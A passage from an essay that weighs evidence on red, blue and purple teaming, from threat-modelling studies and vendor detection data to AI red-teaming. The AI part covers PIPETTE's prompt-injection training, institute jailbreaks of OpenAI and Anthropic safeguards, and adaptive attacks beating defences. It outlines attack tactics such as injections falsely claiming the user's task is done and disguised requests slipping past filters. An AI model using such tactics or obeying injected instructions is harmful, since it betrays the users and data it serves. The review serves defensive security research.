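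The plans contained 147 ideas for reducing threats. Stevens and colleagues call 64% of them new, but that figure combines 33% that participants considered new with 31% that would improve existing safeguards. Participants thought the department already had the remaining 36% in place. Two senior managers judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats they described, but that only 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately. The researchers had added a fictitious entry as a check, and the managers rejected it.

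After 30 days, 20 participants said they regularly used threat modelling in their work, and 21 said they had carried out at least one of their ideas. After 120 days the department had introduced eight kinds of safeguard from the plans, and the researchers measured the results of three:

| Result | Safeguard behind it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 541 intrusion attempts blocked, 194 of them rated high or critical | 1,331 sensors on machines that nobody had monitored | How many would have succeeded; the engineer in charge of the sensors thought that all of them could have |
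| Five hijackings of privileged accounts prevented | A second login step for 80 accounts | Whether the department would soon have added this step anyway |
| Three flaws in a public web server fixed | A 24-hour "bug bounty" trial, in which 17 outside researchers looked for flaws | Whether an attacker would have found the flaws first |

These results are close to the strongest outcome, but the study had no comparison group. Stevens and colleagues argue that the department put the safeguards in "blind spots", so each attack the safeguards caught was a clear improvement. This is good evidence that the sensors and the second login step worked, but weaker evidence that the department needed threat modelling to think of them. The city also moved its security division into the new Cyber Command halfway through the study, and a reorganisation can bring new equipment and priorities by itself. The participants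 were volunteers, who may have been keener than their colleagues. Two hours of ordinary discussion about the department's weaknesses might have produced many of the same ideas.

The training is still a plausible cause of the change, because the department already followed the security standards that applied to it, and those had not led it to adopt measures as basic as a second login step. Researchers could test this by giving the training to half of a group of similar departments and an ordinary meeting of the same length to the other half.

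The study tested threat modelling, not purple teaming. The bug bounty came closest to purple teaming, since outsiders attacked a server with permission and the department fixed what they found. But Stevens and colleagues do not report that anyone attacked the repaired server again, or that the outsiders and defenders worked on the repairs together.

Twelve of the 25 participants said they had discovered capabilities, needs or weaknesses that they had never considered. This supports the case for joint work insofar as it shows that the people responsible for a system miss things. However, the participants found these gaps by answering structured questions, without an attacker's help. An organisation should therefore try such questions, which are cheap, before it pays for a red team.

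Participants' jobs also affected what they noticed. Sixteen of 18 technicians named a digital tool, such as a firewall, as the asset that everything else depended on. Four of six support staff named something less technical, such as funding, policies or relationships with other agencies. A mixed group would have had both kinds of answer, but the participants wrote their plans individually, so the study cannot show whether it would have made better decisions.

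### Experiments on threat analysis

Other researchers have used comparison groups, but mostly to compare techniques. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat*, review several of these experiments. One found no significant difference in productivity or precision between two versions of STRIDE, Microsoft's six-category method. Two others found that people identified more threats with attack trees than with "misuse cases", which describe how someone might abuse a system, though one of these differences was not statistically significant. These experiments measured the lists that participants wrote, which is the second-weakest outcome.

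The order of work may matter more than the technique. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, gave two teams of industry experts up to six hours to analyse an app that updates a vehicle's software. One team used ordinary STRIDE, a "risk-last" method in which the team lists threats and then ranks them. The other used a "risk-first" version, in which the team first decides which assets matter most and then looks only for threats to those.

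| | Risk-last team (3 people) | Risk-first team (4 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Threats reported | 27 | 13 |
| Correct and specific enough to check | 12 | 13 |
| High-priority threats among these | 4 | 8 |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 |

The risk-first team found all four of the other team's high-priority threats and four more. The risk-last team finished about an hour early, but 15 of its 27 entries were too vague to assess. One was that the phone could be hacked, with no explanation of how. A blue team would have the same difficulty with "the assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection".

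Only one team used each method, so the results may differ because of the people rather than the method. The risk-first team had an extra member, and Tuma and colleagues say team dynamics may explain some of the differences in how the teams worked. The result gives modest support to the plan for the hospital's first meeting, in which a clinician and a data protection officer say which harms matter most before anyone designs an attack. It does not show that including these two people would improve the list, because both Volvo teams consisted of security and vehicle specialists.

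Experts usually judge such lists, but they can overlook threats too. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used a more objective check. They took two applications that other developers had deliberately built with a total of 70 flaws and counted how many of these a threat model covered. Their own tool, which uses a language model, covered 65, while Microsoft's established tool covered 39.

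The gap is partly due to unequal conditions. For the larger application, the researchers combined two runs of their tool and gave it extra project documents. When both tools had only the diagrams and descriptions, the new tool covered 53 flaws, still well ahead of Microsoft's. The larger application is a mock bank with an AI customer-support assistant, and Microsoft's tool missed all ten of the assistant's flaws. A hospital that relies on a conventional tool could therefore get a respectable threat model of its web server and almost nothing on its AI assistant.

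Adamov and colleagues measured only coverage, so a tool that listed every threat ever recorded would have scored 100%. Taking a false threat seriously, however, wastes a blue team's time. Mbaka and Tuma designed a randomised experiment that measures both how often people miss real threats and how often they accept false ones. Participants judge a list of threats, half real and half bogus, with or without a data flow diagram and advice from a language model. The researchers tried the design on 41 students before a planned study with professionals.

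### Figures from firms that sell testing

For purple teaming itself, most of the figures come from companies that sell security tests. Security Risk Advisors (2026), a US consultancy, reports on more than 160 purple-team exercises in which it tried over 8,300 attack techniques. Its figures separate attacks that left a log entry from those that raised an alert:

| Technique | Logged | Alerted | Logged without an alert |
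|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing a stolen login ticket ("pass-the-ticket") | 42% | 16% | 26% |
| Downloading documents in bulk from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service | 70% | 24% | 46% |
| Using a scheduled task to keep access to a machine | 66% | 27% | 39% |
| Hiding an attacker's commands in encrypted web traffic | 47% | 10% | 37% |

The last column assumes that every attack that raised an alert also left a log entry. Most of the stolen-ticket attacks left no log entry. For bulk downloads, the most common result was a log entry without an alert, so many clients could improve detection using data they already collect.

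Security Risk Advisors blames the SharePoint gap on poor cooperation between compliance and security staff. If this is right, it supports premise 4, because one group would be holding evidence the other needed. But the other techniques show a similar gap. About a third of logged SharePoint downloads raised an alert, compared with about a fifth of logged attacks that used encrypted web traffic, and those attacks have no obvious connection with compliance. A general shortage of well-designed alerts would explain both gaps.

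The company also found that organisations running two to four exercises a year did significantly better. It concludes that regular testing matters more than an organisation's industry or budget. But organisations choose how often to test, and those with more staff, better equipment or managers who take more interest are likely to test more often and to detect more attacks anyway.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose well-staffed firms detect 40% of attacks and other firms detect 15%, whether or not they test. If 80% of the firms that test frequently are well staffed, frequent testers detect 35% of attacks on average. If only 20% of the firms that rarely test are well staffed, those firms detect 20% on average. The gap of 15 percentage points would be due entirely to staffing.

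Repetition could also raise scores without improving security much, because Security Risk Advisors uses a selected set of techniques and repeat clients may learn to detect those in particular. The company also has a commercial interest in the finding, since it sells the exercises it recommends clients run more often. Frequent testing may well help, but the figures cannot show how much.

Picus Security runs automated attack simulations for its customers on a much larger scale. *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) describes the results of more than 338 million simulated attacks between January and June 2026. Customers' defences prevented 69% of them, up from 62% in 2025. The rise only returned prevention to its 2024 level, since Help Net Security's *Weak alerting and slipping prevention raise risk levels for CISOs* describes a fall from 69% in 2024. The share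 of attacks logged rose from 54% to 58%, but the share that raised an alert stayed at 14%.

If repeated testing were enough to improve detection, that 14% should probably have risen, since Picus's customers can run simulations all the time. The comparison is rough because the customers and the simulated attacks may differ from year to year. Automated simulation also leaves out the step in purple teaming where attackers and defenders work out together why an alert failed. Picus's figures are therefore evidence against relying on testing alone, but provide little evidence about joint work.

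The 14% includes attacks that the defences blocked, which may do no harm even if nobody learns of them. A bigger worry for the hospital is that, once a simulated attacker had logged in, the defences prevented only 37% of actions and only about 10% of attempts to look around and collect data. An assistant that follows a malicious letter would act much like that attacker, searching records with valid permissions.

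A government agency that does not sell security tests found similar weaknesses. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how red teams from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gained control of the central systems that manage accounts and computers at two organisations. Only one organisation detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they make it less likely that the vendors invented the problem.

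None of this work compares organisations that adopted purple teaming with a control group, or follows the same organisations from before their first exercise to some time after it. The vendors' data are good evidence that detection is often poor, but weak evidence that purple teaming improves it. Financial authorities that already require tests such as TIBER-EU could run a better study by choosing at random which firms go first, then having independent testers attack both those firms and the ones still waiting.

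### From finding to fixing

AI produces findings faster than people can deal with them, which makes it harder to repair everything that testers find. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its models to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself, reports flaws to the maintainers, and tracks the reports in a public ledger.

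According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger as of 2 November and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. On this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

Anthropic's own dashboard (2026) gives a higher figure for the same date, with 629 of 5,087 reported flaws patched, or about 12%. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 217 are the flaws among those 629 that the ledger lists as "fixed". Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a flaw as patched once a patch has appeared after Anthropic reported the flaw. The 12% is therefore the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have repaired, though Anthropic warns that users may not have installed the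 patches.

Both percentages will probably rise, because many of the reports are recent. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger between 8 September and 2 November, more than half the total. But it marked only 15 more flaws as fixed in those eight weeks, so the backlog was growing quickly.

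Some of the reports may not describe real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, found that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic did not describe vulnerabilities and six were minor. Nine were still awaiting a decision. Checking reports takes time, which limits premise 1 in practice, because defenders cannot use a finding until they have worked out whether it is true.

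Checking findings before reporting them may help get them fixed. Cornelißen runs a smaller search service that reproduces every flaw before a maintainer sees it, and he says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. Both efforts averaged about eight reports per project, so that number does not obviously explain the difference. However, Cornelißen is describing his own service, and the projects it searched may have had more time or more responsive maintainers.

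Repairs may also come faster when one organisation both finds the flaw and controls the software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim about its own systems. In an earlier update, Anthropic said that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual. Neither figure includes the number of flaws found, so neither gives a repair rate to compare with the 12%.

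Anthropic's reports to maintainers work much like the relay of separate reports criticised in premise 4. Anthropic's relay stalled mainly because people lacked the time to check and fix so many findings, and a joint meeting would not give them more time. The hospital should reserve its IT staff's time for repairs before the red team starts, and ask the testers to reproduce each attack before they report it. If the testers still find more than the staff can fix, the hospital can suspend the assistant until the repairs are ready, an option that open-source maintainers usually lack.

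## Evidence from AI systems

None of the studies of ordinary computer security compared organisations that joined attack and defence with similar ones that kept them apart. The comparison is easier with AI models, because researchers can copy a model, train each copy on a different red team's findings and attack all the copies in the same way. PIPETTE, an automated loop of attack and retraining, is one such experiment. Most of the other evidence comes from AI developers who told outside testers how their safeguards worked and then fixed what the testers found. Their accounts involve real products and staff but have no comparison group.

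### Training an agent on the attacks that beat it

He and colleagues start with an agent doing a task for its user, such as paying a bill. A red-team model, which starts as a copy of the agent's own model, writes a prompt injection to make the agent do something else, and the researchers place it in material the agent reads during the task. If the agent obeys, the red-team model earns a reward and the injection goes into a training set. After 250 steps, the researchers train the agent to finish its user's tasks despite the injections in the set. They use either imitation, where the agent copies what it did when there was no injection, or reward, where it tries the task and scores only if it finishes and ignores the injection.

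The researchers first compared two existing red-team methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of 560 training tasks and collected 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. But training on PISmith's injections produced the weaker defender. The researchers tested both trained agents on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a separate benchmark, using three attacks that were absent from both agents' training. When the agents were trained by reward, the strongest attack succeeded on 47.5% of tasks against the agent trained on PISmith's injections and on 27.5% against the agent trained on RL-Hammer's.

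The table gives the success rate of the strongest unseen attack in each of the four versions of the experiment. The last column gives results for a third red team, which He and colleagues built after seeing the other results.

| Agent and training | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE's red team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, by reward | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, by imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
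| Llama-8B, by reward | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, by imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

With 40 tasks, each success changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points. The gap between PISmith and RL-Hammer is eight tasks in the top row but one or two in the others, and PISmith did better in one row. The experiment is good evidence that a red team's success rate does not predict how much its findings will help the defender, but weak evidence that a higher rate does harm.

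### Many wordings of one trick

He and colleagues think PISmith and RL-Hammer kept reusing a few strategies. Once a red-team model finds that it can fool agents by claiming the user's task is already complete, it can collect rewards by repeating that claim across tasks. Both methods include a bonus for variety, but they measure variety by differences in wording, so a red-team model can earn the bonus by rephrasing a sentence or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of these injections may learn to resist only one trick.

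To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful injection worked and reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic strategies. A second model then scored, from 0 to 1, how fully the list explained a set of attacks the red team had never seen. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's list levelled off at about 0.20, and the score for PISmith's list stopped improving early in training even as its collection grew.

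PIPETTE changes the red team's reward. Only successful injections get a bonus, equal to 1 minus the injection's score against the current list, so a familiar trick that scores 0.9 gets 0.1 and an entirely new one gets close to 1. The researchers update the list every 25 steps and keep the old entries, which stops the red team from returning to an earlier trick and being rewarded for it again. This list explained the unseen attacks much better, at about 0.60. This red team also had the highest success rate in training, 70.54%, and produced the best defender in all four versions, by margins of three to six tasks.

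The explanation is plausible but not settled. Nobody has checked the scoring model against human judgement, and the three red teams differed in how many injections they collected and how they sampled them. He and colleagues say they have not shown that a lack of variety is the only cause.

Training by imitation gave the lowest attack rates in the table, but it made the agents worse at ordinary work. Llama-8B's completion rate on tasks without an attack fell from 40.2% to 29.9%. The full version of PIPETTE therefore uses a different method, which teaches the agent to check whether the latest material contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. The agent also gets feedback on each word or part of a word, based on whether the model would be more likely to write it when told to ignore the injection or when told to obey it. With this training, Llama-8B completed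 41.2% of ordinary tasks. Two larger models, Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, each completed one fewer of the 97 tasks.

He and colleagues then ran two adaptive attacks, each with about 250 attempts per task, on three models trained this way. The attacks succeeded on 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks. But under attack, Qwen3.6-27B completed about 90% of its users' tasks, compared with 97.5% before the training.

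The experiment involved only models, so no defender read a report, no manager decided whether to release anything, and no legal duty ruled out a repair. PIPETTE also ran only one round, so no red team looked for weaknesses that the training might have created. It was a relay in that the red team finished before the defence began. The benefit came from giving the red team a goal that suited the defender. A hospital could do the same without extra meetings by asking its testers to find different ways in and not paying them per successful letter.

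### Testers who knew the safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Much of this work concerned jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. A universal jailbreak works on many forbidden requests, so an attacker who finds one can reuse it.

The UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company shared unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal policy, and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off individual safeguards so the testers could examine the others. The two teams met about once a week. After each set of attacks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute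 attacked them again.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds. OpenAI had patched all seven when it published the card in July, but further testing of the updated system was still to come. By September it had dealt with more than a dozen detailed reports from the institute, some by changing the product, others by changing how it enforced its policies or by retraining its filters.

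This is the best documented case of a developer repeating tests after its fixes. OpenAI says the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Universal attacks were still possible, but finding one took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms, which would probably have got an ordinary user banned. The testers had gained months of experience by then, so they are unlikely to have struggled more because they were less skilled, though they may have used up their best ideas. OpenAI does not give success rates from before and after the fixes.

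In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI to test ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and runs programs for its user. Early access helped CAISI understand how the system was built, and it then attacked the released version. It found two conventional software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. When CAISI combined them with an attack on the AI agent, it succeeded about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day but does not report a retest.

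The case supports Sinha and colleagues' argument that testing parts separately can mislead. Conventional software specialists might have dismissed the two flaws, and AI specialists might not have looked for them. The case is also a good example of a mixed team, although the mix was within the red team.

Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the testers also received models with different levels of protection, descriptions of the safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and the filters' scores during testing. The teams were in contact every day at critical times.

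The testers found that adding false statements to a text could get it past the filters, and that several kinds of disguise could hide a harmful request. Anthropic patched the first weakness and improved its detection of disguised text. In response to one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not similar ones. The institutes tested several successive versions of the filters, so they could retry old attacks, but Anthropic publishes no results from before and after the changes.

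The developers wrote these accounts and had reasons to present the work as a success. NIST confirms that CAISI's research led to the improvements, but CAISI also benefits from that conclusion.

Later tests were less encouraging. In 2026 the UK institute got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and The Decoder reports that the fix could not be verified. For the next model, GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round before release, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security vendor Penligent. OpenAI fixed the reported attacks, but the institute expected more testing to uncover similar ones. OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, mitigates it and tests again. The results show that a year of close cooperation had not made universal jailbreaks rare, but they don't show that the earlier fixes failed, because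 these models were more capable than those of 2025 and the subject was different.

### Hardening agents between releases

OpenAI also uses automated red teams, which can attack a new version of a model as soon as it exists. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one for the agent in its Atlas web browser. The red-team model learns from its successes and failures and can plan attacks with hundreds of steps. When it finds a new technique, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it. The company calls this process a "rapid response loop", according to ITPro.

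A later red-team model, GPT-Red, could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI used its prompt injections to train GPT-5.6, which then resisted GPT-Red's attacks well. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had six times fewer failures than GPT-5.5 on a test of "direct" injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions.

Testing resistance to GPT-Red does retest the model, but with the same attacker that supplied its training material. OpenAI tried to correct for this when it tested its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test came from an attacker that had played no part in the training. Astra also did better than earlier models against unfamiliar attackers that changed their approach over several turns.

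The gains look smaller when an outside company supplies the attacks. On OpenAI's own test of injections hidden in documents and websites, the share that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, cutting failures by a factor of about 18. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, tried 1,810 attacks from its public competitions. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 and 8.5% for Astra, about a third as high. The two tests count failures differently, so the ratios can't be compared closely, but a buyer would learn more from Gray Swan's test.

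Even Gray Swan's test used attacks written before Astra's release. Fixed tests can make a new model look safer than it is, because they often use attacks chosen for having worked on an older one. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its own jailbreak tests. It may also explain part of another improvement OpenAI reports for Astra, a rise from 59% to 91.5% in the share of cyber jailbreaks refused.

Astra differs from GPT-5.6 in many ways besides its training against injections, so its better results cannot all be credited to the link between attack and defence. PIPETTE can separate these causes because each comparison starts from the same model.

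### Strong against old attacks, weaker against new ones

The PIPETTE experiments also show how much a fixed test can miss. In them, He and colleagues ran prepared and adaptive attacks on the same trained models, along with two defences by other researchers, Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD.

| Model | Defence | Average success of prepared attacks | Success of the strongest adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
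| Llama-8B | None | 13.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 17.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 0.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | No added defence | 47.3% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 2.2% | 10.0% |

On Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD and PIPETTE look equally good against prepared attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeds six times as often against SecOPD as against PIPETTE. A developer that ran only the prepared attacks would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

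The two columns are not exactly comparable. The prepared attacks covered 420 tasks, but for the adaptive attacks the researchers chose 40 on which an undefended model had already failed, so some of the increase comes from harder conditions. The adaptive attacker could also see every action the agent took, which a stranger emailing a hospital could not.

Other features of the test favoured the defence. The attacking model was small. It changed its attacks after each failure, but its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. A person who had read the paper might do better than 10%.

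*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reports that adaptive attacks get past existing defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Simple defences can fail even without an adaptive attacker. Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, made almost no difference on Qwen3-4B against a prepared attack that imitated the model's own message format. The attack succeeded 45.7% of the time with the marking and 46.2% without it.

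### Raising the attacker's costs

Developers can reply that a safeguard does not have to be unbreakable to be useful. Anthropic acknowledges in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025) describes a report in which the UK institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but also saw that the safeguards had improved.

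The time an attack takes is one measure of how much a safeguard has improved. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that a jailbreak for biological misuse takes about five hours on a model where other harmful requests take about ten minutes, and attributes the difference to companies' investment in that one area. If so, concentrated work on a safeguard can make an attack take about thirty times as long.

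How much this helps depends on whether each attacker has to do the work of developing the attack. Someone who wants records from one hospital may need dozens of odd letters to find one that works, and the hospital can block the sender after the first few. Similarly, in OpenAI's account of the UK institute's work, the testers set off alarms that would have exposed a real attacker. But if someone spends five hours on a universal jailbreak and publishes it, everyone else can use it without repeating that work. Automated attackers also reduce the human effort, and an attacker can practise on a private copy of an open model without anyone noticing. The argument is therefore strongest for attacks that someone has to develop on a monitored system and cannot easily reuse.

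A developer that relies on attacks taking a lot of effort should measure that effort. In a retest, testers can record whether the attack eventually worked, how many attempts and hours each success took, and how many of those attempts the defenders noticed.

### More testers and better measurement

Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, announced in July 2026, widens the range of people who look for weaknesses. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* says the company has made gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists in particular languages, regions and subjects to join its tests. Pistorius (2026), in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*, reports one gift of $25,000.

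The alliance addresses a gap, because a company's own staff cannot know every language and field. Microsoft attaches no conditions to the gifts, which protects the researchers' independence but means they need not test a Microsoft product or check a fix. The specialist network is closer to purple teaming. Microsoft has not yet reported findings or fixes from either part.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, by Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) of the technology company Infosys, is more useful for interpreting test results than for judging joint work. They warn that a success rate from one session may not recur, so testers should average several runs. They also argue that attacks should suit the application, because a bank's chatbot may look safe or unsafe for irrelevant reasons if testers ask it about subjects other than banking. Among the studies they cover,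 *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* reports that some disguised attacks got past widely used filters up to 100% of the time, and *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* found that simple detectors could match or beat advanced ones on unfamiliar attacks. Both results suggest that buyers should test a filter on attacks its maker has not seen.

### How far the evidence reaches

The results for AI fall in the upper middle of the ranking used for ordinary computer security, which runs from participants' confidence at the bottom to real incidents avoided at the top.

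| Work | Strongest outcome reported | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| PIPETTE | Attacks stopped on retest | Models only, in simulated tasks |
| OpenAI and the UK institute, 2025 | Attacks harder to find on retest | No success rates and no comparison group |
| OpenAI's training of GPT-5.6 and Astra | Attacks stopped on retest | Many other changes between models |
| OpenAI and CAISI, 2025 | Safeguards installed | No retest reported |
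| Anthropic and both institutes, 2025 | Safeguards installed | Later versions tested, but no results published |
| OpenAI and the UK institute on GPT-5.5 | Safeguards installed | Fix not verified |
| Microsoft's alliance | None yet | Too new |

No entry reaches the top of the ranking. Developers may well have prevented real attacks by fixing these weaknesses, but none of the accounts estimates how many. None covers legal duties either. OpenAI shared its internal policy with the UK institute, so the testers knew what the company wanted to block, but that policy is not a legal duty.

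The developers' accounts also leave the cause of the improvement unclear. The government testers brought rare skills, spent months on the work, learned how the safeguards operated and talked regularly to the people who could change them. Any one of these could explain the improvement. If skill and time were enough, a developer could get the same benefit by hiring good testers and reading their reports.

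### A trial of joint work

Researchers could find out by giving many teams the same system to defend. Each team would receive a copy of an email agent like the hospital's, with invented patients and some known weaknesses, and would include defenders, testers and a lawyer. The researchers would assign the teams at random to one of three groups:

| Group | Testing | Contact between testers, defenders and lawyer |
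|---|---|---|
| Ordinary testing | 60 hours | Written reports only |
| Extra testing | 100 hours | Written reports only |
| Joint work | 60 hours | Written reports, plus meetings that take 40 person-hours |

All testers would get the same description of the safeguards, and all defenders would get the same time for repairs. The main comparison is between extra testing and joint work, which take the same number of hours. If both improve on ordinary testing by the same amount, the benefit comes from the additional effort. If joint work does better than extra testing, the meetings provide a benefit that more attacks do not.

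New testers, who do not know which group each team was in, would then attack every repaired agent. They would know how the repairs work, so they could adapt their attacks, and they would have a fixed number of attempts at each of 20 scenarios. Three months later, after an update to the underlying model, they would attack the agents again to see whether the repairs still worked. The researchers would also run ordinary letters through each agent.

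To test premise 4, the system should include a tempting mistake, such as the plan to copy every letter, which would help the defenders but might break data protection law. The researchers would count how many teams changed this plan before their final decision and how many discovered the problem too late.

Suppose that attackers break 30% of scenarios on average after extra testing, that teams typically differ from this average by 20 percentage points, and that joint work would lower the average to 20%. The trial would then need about 63 teams in each of its three groups, or 189 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 32 teams would be enough if each defended two systems, one with meetings and one without, and if a team's two results were moderately correlated. But people who have met once may keep talking, which would make the second system a poor test of working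 apart.
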